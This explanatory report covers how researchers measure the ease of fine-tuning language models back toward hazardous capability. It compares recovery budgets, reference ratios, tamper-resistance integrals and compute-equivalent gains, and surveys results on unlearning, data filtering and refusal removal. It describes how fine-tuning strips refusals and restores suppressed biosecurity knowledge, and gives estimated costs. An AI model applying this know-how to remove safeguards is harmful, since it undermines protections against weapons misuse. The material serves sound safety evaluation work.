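# Measuring how easily a model can be fine-tuned toward dangerous capability

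## What is being measured when a model's ease of fine-tuning is measured?

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model after its developer has finished training it. Most fine-tuning is harmless, as when a hospital trains a language model on its own paperwork or a company trains one on its support tickets. But it can also make a model answer requests that its developer taught it to decline, bring back knowledge that the developer suppressed, or add a skill the model never had. For safety purposes, fine-tunability is how little further training a model needs to reach a stated level of performance on a hazardous task. Developers have good reason to measure it before they publish a model, because they can do very little about it afterwards.

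### Weights, and who gets to train them

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers set most of them in pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. Each adjustment is called a step. Models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, which is also the stage that takes the most computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained fairly small models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Its longest fine-tuning attack on those models used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many.

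Fine-tuning applies the same process to a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the desired responses, and the model learns to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. Either method can adjust all the weights or use low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers trained while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters save a great deal of memory. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Self-Destructing Models* that with adapters and compressed weights, people could already adapt even the largest models on commodity hardware, and that export controls on advanced chips might therefore hinder pretraining but do little to limit fine-tuning.

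A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can offer fine-tuning as a paid service, inspect the data that customers upload, and close accounts. It loses this control over any copy of the weights that is published or stolen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever holds a copy can switch off any filter outside the model, and that nobody can monitor what the copy does or recall it. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Meta gave its Llama model only to approved applicants, but somebody leaked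 it onto BitTorrent.

What then limits misuse, on the model's side, is the training budget of a stranger: money, hardware, data and skill.

### Three outcomes that look alike

People speak loosely of "removing the safeguards", and the phrase covers quite different changes to a model.

Refusal removal means training a model to answer requests it was taught to decline, without teaching it the subject. Developers usually instil refusals through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings, which leave the underlying knowledge in place. Relearning means using fine-tuning to recover knowledge that a developer tried to remove or keep out. The developer may have used unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress knowledge of a chosen subject, or data filtering, which leaves text on that subject out of pretraining. Sometimes the model never had the capability, and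 the attacker has to teach it a new skill.

As a harmless example, suppose a chatbot knows the Harry Potter novels, and its developer trains it to refuse every question about them. To measure how easily someone could reverse this training, an evaluator fine-tunes the chatbot on a few examples of complying with requests and counts how many Harry Potter questions it still refuses. The examples don't need to mention Harry Potter. Once the chatbot stops refusing, its answers should be correct, because it never lost its knowledge of the books.

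Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to them. Asked who Harry Potter is, the model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. It named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. Counting refusals is useless here because the model answers readily but wrongly, so the evaluator has to test whether the knowledge comes back. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned this model on excerpts from the first three books. With 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the whole series, its ability to continue Potter-related text rose close to that of the original Llama 2.

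That experiment can't show whether the knowledge was there all along, because the 8,000 sentences contain enough about Harry Potter to teach some of it to a model that had never been trained on the books. Other evidence from the same study does suggest the knowledge was still there. Without any fine-tuning, the "unlearned" model did about as well as the original on trivia questions, and slightly better on the short-answer ones. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a cleaner design. It splits the suppressed facts into two groups, fine-tunes the model on one, and tests it on the other. The facts are chosen so that none can be guessed from the others, such as the years of unrelated events. If the facts left out of fine-tuning return, the unlearning had hidden them rather than removed them. By the paper's strict standard, a model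 has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the year been 1949.

Someone might want the model to write an eighth Harry Potter novel whose plot stays coherent for six hundred pages. The original Llama 2 never refused to discuss Potter and could answer plenty of trivia, but neither fact is strong evidence of whether it could write the book, or how much training that would take. To measure this, the evaluator has to set whole tasks, keep them out of the training data, and compare the finished work before and after fine-tuning.

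Mixing up these outcomes produces misleading numbers in real tests. The fullest published example of a developer attacking its own model before release is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of long-form biology questions, the release model scored 0.0 and the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. The zero came from refusals, so those two scores alone would greatly exaggerate how much the training taught the model. On tests of debugging laboratory protocols, which the release model had hardly refused, the model stayed below the experts even after training on data aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues could separate the effects because they also trained a version that had only lost its refusals, and reported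 its scores next to those of the fully trained model. They rewarded this version for complying with unsafe prompts until refusals fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on a hard general science test held up. Without such an intermediate model, an evaluator can't tell how much of a gain is new capability.

### What the safeguards do to the weights

Unlearning methods differ in how they suppress a subject. The crudest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so each step increases the loss. Another common method, representation misdirection (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous prompts and preserves it on ordinary ones. In both cases the developer starts from weights that already encode the knowledge, so it is natural to suspect that the knowledge is only hidden.

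Data filtering avoids the suspicion but requires pretraining the model again. O'Brien and colleagues scanned their training documents for terms associated with biological threats and, in one version, used a small classifier to check the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. Their stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining data, and much of what it removed was presumably harmless biology. A filtered model can still use hazardous text that it is given, for instance through a search tool, so a lack of hazardous knowledge in its weights doesn't mean it is unable to help.

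Tamper resistance is how well any such safeguard survives changes to the weights. It is meaningful only relative to a stated attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) draw a comparison with burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or attacks with explosives. Claims about models likewise need to specify which training methods they cover, on what data, and for how long.

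### The tasks that stand in for the danger

Evaluators use proxy tasks, safer tests that stand in for the hazardous capability, because having a model help make a pathogen would be an irresponsible way to test whether it can. How well these tasks track real harm is a separate question.

The most common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Subject experts wrote the biology questions to cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and a model that has successfully unlearned the material should score roughly the same. The test takes little compute to run and a computer can mark it, which explains much of its popularity. However, it was not designed to measure relearning.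 Deeb and Roger had to remove some questions before they could use it, because several relied on the same information and fine-tuning on one could teach the model the answer to another.

Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from working in a laboratory, and troubleshooting tests try to come closer to that work. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench cover failed experiments and errors in written biological protocols, and the non-profit SecureBio has a similar test for virology called VCT. These tests target practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. Wallace and colleagues found that models were furthest behind human experts on this kind of test.

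Capture-the-flag exercises are the usual proxy for hacking ability. Organisers plant a secret string of text in a deliberately vulnerable program or system, and the contestant has to break in and retrieve it. Success is unambiguous, so the exercises suit both reinforcement learning and testing. OpenAI's team trained gpt-oss on high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges and kept the professional ones for the final evaluation. They also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks that the model must explore, chaining many dependent steps into one operation. The ranges come closest to testing long-horizon skill, but are simpler than a real company's systems. The team considers a poor score strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack on its own, but does not think a good score would prove the model dangerous.

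### How high, and how cheaply

Once an evaluator has picked an outcome and a task, there are two things to measure. The first is the ceiling, the best result the evaluator reaches by fine-tuning with large resources, which shows how high a well-funded attacker could push the score. The second is the recovery budget, the steps, examples, tokens or compute needed to reach a recovery threshold. The evaluator sets this threshold as the score or loss at which the capability counts as restored.

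The ceiling and the recovery budget can both be read off a graph of the score on the hazardous task against fine-tuning compute. The ceiling is the score at which this capability-per-compute curve flattens out, and the recovery budget is the compute at which it crosses the threshold. The two measures can rank models differently. One model might reach 60% within fifty steps but never get past 62%, while another needs five thousand steps to reach 60% but ends at 85%. If 60% is already dangerous, the first model is the riskier one to leave available. If the danger only starts at 80%, only the second is dangerous.

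Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the most capability an attacker could get from fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical knowledge, a compute budget of perhaps millions of dollars, and access to OpenAI's best training methods, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The result is evidence of what a state or a rich criminal group might achieve, but much weaker evidence of what a hobbyist could do with hardware rented for a weekend.

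Research on unlearning and tamper resistance mostly reports budgets, such as the number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover a capability. Step counts are a poor guide to how difficult an attack is. Casper and colleagues caution that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether obtaining suitable training data is a serious obstacle. A safeguard can therefore multiply the recovery budget by a hundred and still leave the attack within anyone's reach.

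### Where the idea came from

The practice of timing a model's recovery began in work on privacy. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) wanted to delete chosen pictures, or a person's face, from a trained image classifier without retraining it from scratch. As one check, they retrained the scrubbed network on the deleted pictures and counted the passes through the data before the loss fell to a fixed threshold, which they called re-learn time. For comparison, they used a network that had never seen the pictures. Two simple deletion methods did well on error rates, but the networks relearned the pictures very quickly, which suggested that the information was still in the weights.

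Large language models usually have no comparison network, since few people can afford to pretrain a second model on data that leaves out the subject. Deeb and Roger regard this as the main weakness of relearning time. If knowledge returns after two hundred steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast. They add that a method that only slows fine-tuning will look as if it removes information.

Henderson and colleagues set out to produce that slowness. They proposed "task blocking", which means preparing a model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes as much data or compute as starting from a randomly initialised one. They distinguished how well an attacker does with a fixed number of examples from how much compute the attacker needs to reach a fixed performance, and tested only the first. Their method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the starting weights so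 that the attack goes badly. In a trial, they blocked a language model from learning to infer people's gender from biographies while keeping its ability to identify their professions. An attacker with fifty attempts at tuning the settings did about as badly as with a randomly initialised model. The trial used a very small model and only one harmful task, which was known in advance.

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, turned the idea into conditions that a defence for large language models should meet, defined in terms of the attacker's training budget. The defended model must resist harmful training, stay about as good at ordinary tasks, and hold up against harmful data that the defender never saw. Preferably it should also remain easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes, because otherwise ordinary users would have an innocent reason to break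 the defence. Strong resistance means that harmfulness never passes the defender's threshold, however many steps the attacker takes, which is a claim about the ceiling. Weak resistance means only that passing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows, which is a claim about the recovery budget. The framework covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's team relied on a year later.

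Researchers still test defences along these lines. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a method called BECON and evaluates it for resistance, retained usefulness and trainability. BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and strengthening the resistance reduces general performance somewhat. In the 2024 terminology, this is weak resistance, so the method's value depends on the attacker's budget.

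## Which metrics have been proposed, and how is each computed?

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much training an attacker needs. To compare them in a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives models A and B the same adversarial fine-tuning and tests both with four-option multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject, before fine-tuning and after 1, 3 and 10 million tokens.

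| Fine-tuning tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 45% |
| 1 million | 60% | 52% |
| 3 million | 61% | 60% |
| 10 million | 62% | 80% |

A starts out guessing, improves abruptly and then hardly moves. B knows something already and keeps learning.

### Steps, examples, tokens and compute

The simplest metric is the recovery budget. Write S(b) for the score after a training budget b, and τ for the recovery threshold. Then

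recovery budget = the smallest b for which S(b) ≥ τ.

With τ at 60%, A needs 1 million tokens and B needs 3 million, so A is easier to fine-tune. But this ranking depends heavily on the threshold. If we join the points in the table with straight lines, both models cross 50% at about 0.7 million tokens, and B is the first to reach any score above about 61%. A is therefore easier to fine-tune only when τ is between about 50% and 61%.

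The precision of the budget also depends on how often the evaluator tests the model. The evaluator tested A at 0 and 1 million tokens but not in between, so A may have crossed 60% well before 1 million. If a model never reaches the threshold, the evaluator can report only a lower bound. For example, A's budget for a 70% threshold is "more than 10 million tokens".

Papers often give the budget in steps, which are hard to compare because both the number of examples in a batch and their length vary from study to study. The conversions are

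tokens = steps × examples per batch × tokens per example

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and compute is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 is a rule of thumb for training that updates every weight. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training with low-rank adapters needs closer to 4 than 6, because the original weights stay fixed. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and for these only the active weights count. Reinforcement learning costs more than the formula suggests because the model also has to generate its attempts.

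*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) fine-tunes each model for 500 steps, with 8 examples per batch and up to 2,048 tokens per example, for a total of at most 8.2 million tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly an hour on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 64 examples per batch, the same 500 steps would cover up to 65 million tokens and take eight times as many operations. By the same calculation, the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, some thirty times as many as the *TamperTest* run.

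Converting to compute can also reverse a ranking. If A has 70 billion weights and B has 7 billion, A needs 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach 60% and B needs only 1.3 × 10¹⁷, although B processes three times as many tokens.

Measuring tokens or compute still leaves out much of what an attack requires. A million training tokens might be a million different tokens or a hundred thousand repeated ten times, and the smaller dataset is probably much easier to collect. The reported budget also normally covers only the successful run, even if the attacker tried twenty settings to find one that worked. Counting examples better reflects the effort of writing or finding data, but it counts a one-line question the same as a long document.

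### Dividing by a reference model

Deeb and Roger's objection to relearning time was that nobody can tell whether a given number of steps is fast. One remedy is to divide the recovery budget by that of a reference model, ideally one that never saw the subject:

relative budget = recovery budget of the tested model ÷ recovery budget of the reference model.

The result has no unit. If both runs use the same batches, it is the same in steps as in tokens.

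Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, proposed a ratio of this kind for image classifiers that have to forget a whole class of pictures. They had noticed that some unlearned networks regain much of their accuracy within very few steps but take a long time to regain the rest. Anyone who waited for full recovery would conclude that the deletion had been thorough. They therefore stop the clock once accuracy on the forgotten class comes within a margin α of the original network's, and suggest 5 to 10% for α. If r is the number of batches a network needs to get that close, the anamnesis index is

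AIN = r(unlearned network) ÷ r(network retrained without the class).

An index of 1 means that the unlearned network relearns the class no faster than a network that never saw it. Values far below 1 mean that the network still holds information about the class. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, two deletion methods scored 0.81 and 0.11, so a network treated with the worse method relearned the class about nine times as fast as one that had never seen it. Chundawat and colleagues also count values far above 1 against a method, because they suggest changes to the weights so large that an outsider could detect the deletion. That makes sense for privacy, but a developer about to publish a model's weights would welcome even an index of 50, provided the model still worked.

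The index is unreliable when the reference learns very quickly. For two other network designs it was 211 and 212, because the retrained network reached the target in a single pass through the data, which made the denominator tiny. In another case, the "unlearned" network still recognised 99.37% of the handwritten digits it was supposed to have forgotten, yet its index was a perfect 1. The reference had presumably reached the target by the first check, so the ratio could not fall below 1. Evaluators should therefore publish both budgets along with the ratio.

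Large language models rarely come with a reference model that was not trained on the subject, although the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could serve as one. An easier choice is the same model before the developer added the safeguard. The ratio then shows how much the safeguard adds to the effort of an attack, but not whether any knowledge remains in the weights.

### Adding up the whole run

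A recovery budget depends on one point of the curve. Another metric uses the whole curve by averaging the score over the run, which is equivalent to measuring the area under the curve. Model A averages about 59% over the 10 million tokens and model B about 65%, so B is easier to fine-tune by this measure. However, the average depends on where the evaluator stops. Over the first 3 million tokens, A averages slightly more than B, at 54.5% against 53.5%.

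Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use an area to measure how slowly an unlearned model recovers. They object to earlier studies that timed relearning in seconds, since such timings reveal little about how the learning proceeds and give no hint of how to improve a method. Their metric, relearning convergence delay, takes the gap between the model's current error on the forgotten data and the lowest error that training on those data can reach. It adds up this gap over the steps of relearning:

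RCD ≈ sum over steps t = 0, 1, …, K of (error at step t − lowest reachable error).

The unit is error multiplied by steps, and a larger value means slower relearning. The exact definition is an integral over infinitely long training. Tran and Woo prove that the part of the integral they cut off shrinks exponentially as K grows, but their theory assumes smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which large neural networks don't have.

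The delay depends heavily on the choice of lowest reachable error. Suppose the error in the invented example is the percentage of wrong answers, and each model's own final score sets its lowest level. A's delay is then 26 (in percentage points times millions of tokens) and B's is 150, so B looks far more resistant. If both models are instead measured against B's final 80%, A's delay rises to 206 and A looks more resistant. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that every starting point leads to the same optimum. The metric also uses the error on the data that the model is relearning, so it can't distinguish recovered knowledge from fresh memorisation, whereas Deeb and Roger's held-out facts can.

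Neither metric so far requires the model to stay useful. An attacker gains little from a model that can answer questions about pathogens but has lost the ability to write a coherent paragraph, and a developer gains little from a defence that ruins the model. This is the reason for a utility constraint. TamperTest builds one into its score. At each checkpoint it computes a tamper resistance score, and it then integrates the scores over the run to get the tamper resistance integral, or TRI:

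TRS(t) = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology questions) × (mean accuracy on three general tests)

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from the first step to the last.

Dahlgren and Muhamed evaluate every 100 steps, on 100 fixed questions per test, because testing only before and after the attack can't distinguish a model that resists for 400 steps before failing from one that fails at step 50. They multiply the safety and capability scores at each checkpoint, because with separate averages a model could score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. The formula gives the TRI in steps, but the published values run from 0.145 to 0.358, which makes sense only if they are averages over the run. The raw integrals over 500 steps would be between about 70 and 180.

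A version of Llama 3 protected by TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, has the lowest value. (The paper's table gives 0.145 and its text 0.161.) The model's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing would have got 25%, so the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Its general accuracy averaged 14%. A test of hazardous knowledge alone would have made the model look very safe, but multiplying safety by general accuracy gives it a low score.

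A more serious weakness is that the TRI does not subtract what the model knew before the attack. A model that answers 70% of the biology questions from the start will have a low TRI even if fine-tuning changes nothing. Eight of the eleven models in the comparison had no tamper defence, so there was no removed knowledge for the attack to restore. Their scores probably reflect their prior biology knowledge and general capability at least as much as any resistance to training. In the invented example, if both models keep a general accuracy of 60% throughout, A's TRI is 0.24 and B's is 0.21. A would therefore count as more tamper-resistant, although it reaches 60% on the hazardous test with a third of the training B needs.

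Small differences in TRI mean little. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, and the undefended comparison model, from a slightly later Llama release, scored 0.316. Halving the batch size for that undefended model changed its score by 0.022, more than four times the gap. The rankings were fairly consistent across four kinds of attack data, but every run used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a framework that searches over the attack's settings separately for each model and each attack, and reports safety alongside usefulness. Its results should be closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

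### Older measures of learning effort

Researchers were measuring the effort of learning a task long before anyone applied the idea to open weights. They mostly wanted to know what information a model encodes in its representations, the internal numbers it computes from an input. They usually froze the model, trained a small classifier called a probe on its representations, and reported the probe's accuracy.

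Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot the probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples n. With L(n) for that loss and ε for the loss that counts as solving the task, they define

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = sum over n of (L(n) − ε), counting only the terms above zero.

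Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to recover the capability. Surplus description length, like Tran and Woo's metric, is computed as an area, but the area stops growing once the model solves the task. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Whitney and colleagues found a real case of the reversal between A and B when they compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 training examples, the representation from a network trained on unlabeled digits gave the lowest loss. With 31,936 examples, it gave the highest loss of the three, and the representation from a network trained on photographs gave the lowest. The photograph representation reached a loss of 0.1 with 3,395 examples, while the digit representation never reached it. With only 60 examples, an evaluator could report only that every representation needed more than 60 to reach that target.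 Whitney and colleagues consider this an advantage of setting the target in advance, since comparing losses at 60 examples would have produced a clear but misleading winner.

Description length is easiest to understand as a problem of sending messages. Alice has a list of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compute the cost in stages. Alice sends the first block of answers without any help from a model. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next message, and they retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. With K possible answers and t₁ answers in the first block,

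description length = t₁ × log₂ K − sum over later answers of log₂ p(correct answer),

where p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. For a thousand four-option questions, the cost is 2,000 bits if nothing is learned. If the first hundred are enough for the probe to give every later correct answer a probability of one half, the cost falls to 1,100 bits.

This measure can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. Voita and Titov trained probes to label words by part of speech, and also to reproduce random labels assigned to each word. On the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, at 96.3% against 93.7%. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. The real labels took fewer because they followed patterns that the probe could learn early, whereas it had to memorise the random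 labels word by word.

An evaluator could use the same calculation to compare how readily two models learn a hazardous subject. The result would still depend on the learning procedure. The experiments in both papers trained only a probe, whereas an attacker can change the whole model. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a task such as breaking into a network, which has no fixed list of answers to predict.

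### What earlier training is worth

Fine-tuning can require little data because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measure this benefit as an amount of data. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. Effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python, in characters, that the Python-only model would have needed to match the fine-tuned model's loss. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, D_T was roughly a thousand times the amount of fine-tuning data.

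When fine-tuning data was scarce, their results fitted a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For the move from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much fine-tuning data raises D_T by only about half, while ten times as many parameters multiplies it by about 2.4. The effective data multiplier is the total effective data, D_F + D_T, divided by D_F, and it shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated down to a single character of Python and estimated that, for a model the size of GPT-3, English pretraining was equivalent to about 370 million characters of code.

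Pretraining can help a model early in fine-tuning but leave it with a higher final loss. In "Scaling Laws for Transfer", the smallest pretrained models, when fine-tuned on the largest Python datasets, finished with a higher loss than models of the same size trained from scratch. The paper calls this ossification and leaves open whether better training settings would prevent it. Model A's early jump and long plateau would look similar.

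To compute D_T for a hazardous subject, an evaluator would have to train models from scratch on hazardous text, which is expensive and undesirable. D_T is also based on loss, which may not track success at a task, and Hernandez and colleagues tested it only on next-token prediction in Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) predicts loss directly from the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data. It drops D_T because converting its own formula into effective data gives an unwieldy expression. In that formula, unlimited fine-tuning brings every model down to the same loss, however much pretraining it had, so the formula wouldn't fit two models with different ceilings, like A and B.

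Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert the benefit of an improvement into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = training compute that would reach the improved score without the improvement ÷ training compute actually used.

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much more training compute would produce the same improvement as a technique such as fine-tuning. If a fine-tuned model scores as well as an untuned one trained with ten times as much compute, the gain is 10. "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed published results on fine-tuning, tool use, prompting and similar techniques, but included no new experiments. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the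 original training.

The gain does not include the resources used to achieve the improvement, so it has to be read alongside the recovery budget. It also relies on the assumption that more of the same training would eventually raise the score. This assumption fails in the two cases that matter most for safety. A larger training run does not by itself undo refusal training, and if the developer filtered a subject out of the data, more of the same data may never supply it. In either case, the gain from a successful attack would be infinite or undefined.

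### The full curve, its ceiling, and who gains from each model

A capability-per-compute curve keeps the information that a single number throws away, but a curve from one run describes only that run. To describe the model, the evaluator has to try several attacks and record the best score available at each price:

S*(C) = the highest score from any attack that costs at most C and leaves general ability above a stated minimum.

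The horizontal axis shows fine-tuning compute in operations, usually on a logarithmic scale because attackers' compute budgets differ by factors of thousands. The vertical axis uses the test's own unit. Hernandez and colleagues plotted loss on Python against fine-tuning compute. A curve for a hazardous skill also needs a task score and preferably the dataset size for each point, since an attacker may run out of data before compute.

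The ceiling is S*(C) at the largest budget the evaluator can manage, in the same unit as the test score. It doesn't measure how small a budget an attacker needs to get close to it. It is only a lower bound on what the model could do, because a better attack might exist. In the example, A gains one point between 3 and 10 million tokens, so 62% may well be close to its limit under that attack. B gains twenty points over the same range, so its 80% reflects where the evaluator stopped.

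Which of the two models is more dangerous depends on how much fine-tuning the user can do. Someone who only asks the model questions gets more from B, which already scores 45% while A scores at chance. With enough data and compute to fine-tune on 1 million tokens, A is more useful by eight points. Based on the straight lines used earlier, A stays ahead until about 3.4 million tokens, after which B leads again, by eighteen points at 10 million.

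A developer worried about hobbyists with small datasets might therefore be more reluctant to release model A, but only if a model scoring 60% makes some harm possible that a model scoring 52% does not. A state or a rich criminal group would choose model B. B's score was still rising when the test ended, so its developer would need to extend the run before release.

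## How much fine-tuning restores knowledge that was removed or never taught?

A short fine-tuning run usually restores most of the knowledge that a developer suppressed in a finished model. Knowledge that the developer kept out of pretraining generally takes longer to restore, and some newer methods that intervene while the model is still learning make recovery slower still. Published fine-tuning budgets range from two or three training steps to more than ten thousand, but much of that variation comes from differences in how the studies define recovery.

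### Suppressing knowledge in a finished model

RMU was released in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark and has since become the usual baseline. It lowered scores on hazardous questions and resisted automated searches for prompts that would recover the answers well, although Deeb and Roger note that hand-written prompts later succeeded. TAR, from the same year, is designed specifically to resist fine-tuning, but its own paper showed that it was vulnerable to attacks that train only low-rank adapters. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it is expensive and delicate to train, and because other groups had found that it made the model less fluent and did not reliably resist fine-tuning.

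Deeb and Roger measured how much knowledge such methods leave behind, working mainly with Llama 3 8B. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell by no more than 5%. For their split test, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the suppressed questions and held out 157. They used each training question at most six times, for a total of at most 3,768 training examples, probably well under a million tokens.

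Their recovery rate is a ratio:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text to be kept, and training on wrong answers. The rate was at least 88% for all three methods on facts from pretraining, including the years of historical events and a cleaned-up version of WMDP. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered much of the suppressed knowledge.

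The one exception was a test in which Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate for the other two methods stayed below 35%. A rate of zero is practically impossible on multiple-choice questions, because guessing gets some of them right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on them after the same attack, so the two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, tests on facts taught through fine-tuning make unlearning look more durable than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

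They also checked that their attack finds hidden knowledge when it is known to be there. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers until accuracy reached 98%, then ran the unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

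### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

A model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to recover. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-weight models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with adapters. For comparison, they attacked the unfiltered model and versions of it with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the chosen subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues plotted accuracy over the run but did not measure how many steps it took to reach a fixed threshold, so the 10,000-step figure partly reflects when they stopped.

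Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, so a fine-tuned model could raise its score by learning test-taking tricks. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On a second set of 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options.

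O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. They expect the training data to be harder to obtain than the compute. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time.

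The protection from filtering also seems limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge.

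In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a fixed threshold. They trained models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. Because filters make mistakes and many articles on other subjects contain some biology, their method, selective gradient masking, keeps the biology articles but controls where the model stores what it learns from them. It reserves a small part of the network (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer), and articles labelled as biology can change only this part. During training on a sample of other articles, the method switches off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

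Biology from unlabelled articles also tends to collect in the reserved part. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, a model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

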